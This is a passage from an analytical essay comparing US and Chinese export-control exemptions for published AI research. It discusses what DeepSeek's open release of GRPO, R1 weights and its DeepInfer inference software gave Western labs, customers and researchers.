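Neither exception applies to PPO or RLHF, so these export controls would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing its papers. The exclusion also doesn't require a company to publish anything, so OpenAI could keep o1's method to itself. To keep future papers like these from foreign competitors, the US government would need a different rule or the authors' cooperation.

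China has proposed a similar exemption. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, including 23 in AI, such as large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases, academic papers or similar routes, so the restrictions would not cover GRPO or the published parts of R1's training. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the revised list takes effect.

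The American exemption covers a manuscript on its way to publication, whereas the Chinese one covers only research that is already public. Xinhua's Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that under the Chinese draft, developers making new open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences and could in practice proceed as soon as they filed. A company releasing a successor to R1 might therefore have to file first if the model contained a listed technology. Offering foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface would need no licence.

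In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) say they think the reaction to the draft is overblown because approval for open-source releases would be automatic. They acknowledge that many people who follow geopolitics think the draft matters more, since the government could later use the same framework to regulate China's AI industry.

### What DeepSeek's openness gave others

In arguments over DeepSeek and openness, LeCun thought everyone could profit from open work, while others expected DeepSeek's example to make governments more cautious. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have speculated since R1's release that China will eventually force its developers to be less open, yet the open releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also asked for AI to be secure and controllable.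 That month, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. China now faces a question similar to the one about OpenAI's papers, which is whether withholding its work would slow competitors abroad.

Some Americans argue that competition with China is a reason for more openness. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) includes Lambert's case for American investment in open models as a response to Chinese competition. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and Brand and Lambert took this as further evidence that the US needs its own open models.

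Much of this debate concerns model weights, which carry different risks from papers. Someone who downloads R1 gets a working model without DeepSeek's safety filter, while a reader of the GRPO paper still needs a base model, computing power and the skill to use them.

Any estimate of the harm done by Western openness must also count the benefits of DeepSeek's own openness. Several Western laboratories have released models trained with GRPO or on R1's answers. Brand and Lambert say that Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's. They also report that in October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models. They know of no other leading laboratory that has shared such a tool, and they expect it to lower the price of using DeepSeek's models or raise the profits of companies that host them. Customers benefit when they can choose cheaper models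 and run them on their own machines, at some loss to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Research also benefited, because DeepSeek's published formula and released weights allowed Liu and colleagues to examine GRPO's biases and V3's base model.

Some of these gains would have happened without DeepSeek. Western developers could have used leave-one-out REINFORCE instead of GRPO, just as DeepSeek could have managed without PPO. R1's reasoning text was harder to replace, because OpenAI hid o1's.
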